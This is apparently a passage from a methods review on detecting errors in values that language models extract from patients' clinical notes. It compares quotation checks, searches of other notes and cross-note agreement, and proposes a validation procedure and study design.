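A quotation check uses only the note from which the value was extracted. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested statements against the rest of the patient's record.

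1. Split the text under review into statements, either whole sentences or single claims.
2. Split the patient's notes into facts in the same way and store them with their dates and note types.
3. For each statement, retrieve the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
4. Have a judge model decide whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

The test of VeriFact used hospital summaries for 100 patients, some written by doctors and some by a model. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, and further review settled their disagreements. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of single claims.

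Chung and colleagues conclude that the system checks facts better than the average clinician, but its agreement with the final labels isn't directly comparable to clinicians' agreement with one another. The final labels combine several clinicians' opinions, so they contain less noise than one clinician's labels, and a clinician would probably match them more often than they would match another clinician. High agreement was also easier to reach because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time.

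Agreement was lower on doctors' own summaries, about 79% even after the team merged the two negative verdicts. The doctors knew things that were missing from the available notes. Chung and colleagues also warn that the system treats the record as true, so it can accept an outdated or copied error as support. It does not look for missing information.

When a judge searches a patient's notes for text that bears on a proposed value, seeing that value may bias its verdict. Comparing values extracted separately from different notes avoids this bias, but it requires two notes that document the field, whereas a search requires only one.

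Suppose that none of a patient's five notes mentions smoking, but the model returns "former smoker" for all five. Comparing the answers across notes shows perfect agreement, whereas a search of the notes finds no relevant text and should return "not addressed". Suppose instead that one letter gives a patient's correct age at first seizure, 4, while ten other notes repeat 14. A comparison flags this patient once somebody removes the copies, but a search for evidence of 14 would retrieve ten passages that support it and one that contradicts it, and might well confirm the wrong age.

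| Problem | Quotation check | Search of other notes | Comparison of extracted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value, and no note mentions the field | Usually detects it | Usually detects it | Misses it if the inventions match |
| Genuine quotation that doesn't support the value | Misses it | May detect it | Detects it if the model reads another note correctly |
| Wrong statement in one note | Misses it | May detect it | Detects it if a separate note is right |
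| Wrong statement copied into many notes | Misses it | Likely to accept it | Misses it if every note has the error |
| Value that the model failed to extract | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

These are expectations from how the methods work. No study has compared all three on the same notes.

### A small test with two heart reports

*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether disagreement between two documents predicts extraction errors. The study used reports on patients who had a CT scan of the heart's arteries and then, within 90 days, an invasive test in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. A model extracted how narrow each artery was from both reports. Radiologists separately labelled some of the CT reports.

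Both kinds of check were available for 138 arteries in 57 patients. The two reports disagreed about whether 42 of these arteries were seriously blocked. Disagreement gave no useful warning of extraction errors, since the model's error rate on the CT reports was 4 in 42 (9.5%) when the two reports disagreed and 12 in 96 (12.5%) when they agreed.

The result doesn't rule out using the check for other fields. The two tests measure narrowing differently, and CT tends to overestimate it, so most of the disagreements probably reflected real differences between the tests. Many extraction errors were also too small to affect the comparison. In a larger labelled set, 103 of 110 errors were off by one step on a six-step scale, which often would not change whether an artery counted as seriously blocked. The radiologists labelled only the CT reports, so errors in reading the second report could also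 explain some disagreements.

The model's own probabilities were more useful. The team measured the gap between the two most likely choices at the least certain point of each answer. Adding this gap to information about the patient's disease raised the AUC for finding extraction errors from 0.805 to 0.862, but did not significantly improve the prediction of disagreement between reports. On its own, the gap had an AUC of only 0.580, so it can supplement other checks but not replace them.

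### A working procedure

The evidence supports using the agreement check as one step among several. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step addresses a weakness that at least one study has measured.

1. Choose a stable field with many possible values, such as age at first seizure. For a yes-or-no field with a common default answer, spend the effort on expert labels instead. Leave out near-empty notes and note types that rarely document the field, and read a sample of the excluded notes to see what they contain. Sivaraman and colleagues let their researchers choose notes with database queries for similar reasons.
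2. Extract from each note separately and require a quotation for every value, including "no". Look for the quotation in the note, allowing for spacing, punctuation and omitted words. Send unmatched quotations to a reviewer. For the others, have a person or a second model decide whether the words answer the question about this patient.
3. Remove copied passages. The quotation helps here because it marks where to apply the ten-word test. Count notes that share the passage as one source, unless the shared words come from a template.
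4. Compare values within a suitable time window. The whole record is suitable for age at first seizure, a single encounter may suit smoking status, and drain output needs notes from the same day. Do not compare two kinds of measurement as if they were one field.
5. Subtract the different-patient baseline and report the gap for each field, along with coverage and the number of patients who have fewer than two separate sources. There may be many such patients once the copies are gone.
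6. Send discordant values to review, together with a random sample of concordant ones. Add random samples of patients with a single value and patients with only abstentions. Reviewers should not know which group a case came from.

Because models share errors, a judge model in the second step should not replace people in the final one.

### Why reviewing only flagged values is not enough

Reviewing the flagged cases shows what fraction of them are wrong, which is the check's precision, but not how many errors the check missed, because those are in the unflagged cases that nobody reviewed.

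In a hypothetical cohort of 10,000 patients, the check flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 400 of these have a spurious value, so precision is 40%. If 1% of the other 9,000 also have one, the check has missed 90 patients and its sensitivity is 82% (400 of 490). If 10% do, it has missed 900 and its sensitivity is 31% (400 of 1,300). Reviewing only the flagged patients would give the same results in both cases, so it can't establish the check's sensitivity.

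Reviewers can estimate how many errors the agreement check misses by examining a random sample of the unflagged patients. Suppose the check flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 400 of those flagged have extraction errors. Reviewers then examine 300 unflagged patients and find errors in 9, or 3%. That suggests the check missed about 270 patients with errors and has a sensitivity of about 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, so the sensitivity could be from roughly 44% to 74%. The sample also allows an estimate of the error rate in the whole cohort, which is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 3%, or 6.7%.

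In a real example of a different kind of warning, Hooman and colleagues flagged 571 negative answers about which the model had been uncertain. Of these, 53 were missed findings, a precision of 9.3%. Because the clinician had labelled every note, we can also calculate the warning's sensitivity. With 702 positive labels and a recall of 0.702, the system had missed about 209 findings, so the warning caught roughly a quarter of them. A team that reviewed only the 571 flagged answers could not have known about the other 156.

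### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would measure the check's sensitivity and precision on separate notes about the same patients. It should include at least one stable field with many possible values, one stable yes-or-no field and one field that changes slowly.

Two experts would record the value each note gives for the field, or mark the field as not documented, without seeing the model's answers or the patient's other notes. A third would settle disagreements. A separate reviewer would then use the whole record to decide the patient's most likely true value. The study needs both sets of labels because the experts' labels show whether the model read the note correctly, and the reviewer's show whether the note was right.

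Sensitivity would be the share of patients whose values disagree among those with at least one spurious value, and precision would be the share with at least one spurious value among those whose values disagree. The study should report both measures separately for fabrications and misreadings, count source errors separately, and repeat the analysis after removing copied text. It should also run the quotation check and repeat the extraction several times on the same notes, since the agreement check is worth using only if it finds errors that these simpler methods miss.

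The number of patients to label depends on how common errors are. Schwethelm and colleagues used a standard formula, *n* = 1.96²*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*², where *p* is the expected proportion and *m* the margin of error. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 6 percentage points, they needed 171 cases per section. To estimate a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 points, a study needs about 96 patients with a spurious value. If 5% of patients have one, the study must label notes for about 1,900 patients. Labelling all the flagged patients and a random share of the others, then weighting the results, could reduce the work.

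Natural errors may still include too few fabrications, so the study should also create notes in which the right answer is to abstain. Researchers would delete the relevant passage from notes that document the field, then rerun the extraction.

A test of whether a model abstains when information is missing has to delete the information without saying so in the note. Otherwise, abstention would look far more reliable than it is. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested this on synthetic notes that described the order of two events. A language model answered for 58.9% of the notes, but for none of them after a sentence saying that the timing was missing was added to the end of each otherwise unchanged note. When an editor removed the timing without saying so, the model still answered for 27.7% of the notes, compared with 75.6%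 before the edit. A BERT model didn't abstain on any of 81 such notes.

Andrew also had the editor make small wording changes to other copies while keeping the timing, to show whether editing alone affected the answers. The new study should do the same, but people should check the edits, because Andrew used the same language model to edit the notes, check the edits and take the test. Facts are hard to delete because clinicians repeat themselves. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed verification, often because the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

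Researchers can delete the passage from one note for some patients, to see how often an invented value conflicts with a documented one, and from every note for others, to see how often the invented values match. Suppose they delete it from both notes of 2,000 patients, and the model invents a value for 3% of the edited notes. About two patients should have invented values from both notes if the inventions are independent, and about 60 if the model always repeats itself. Comparing invented values across patients would then show whether the model uses one default for everyone or guesses from each patient's characteristics.
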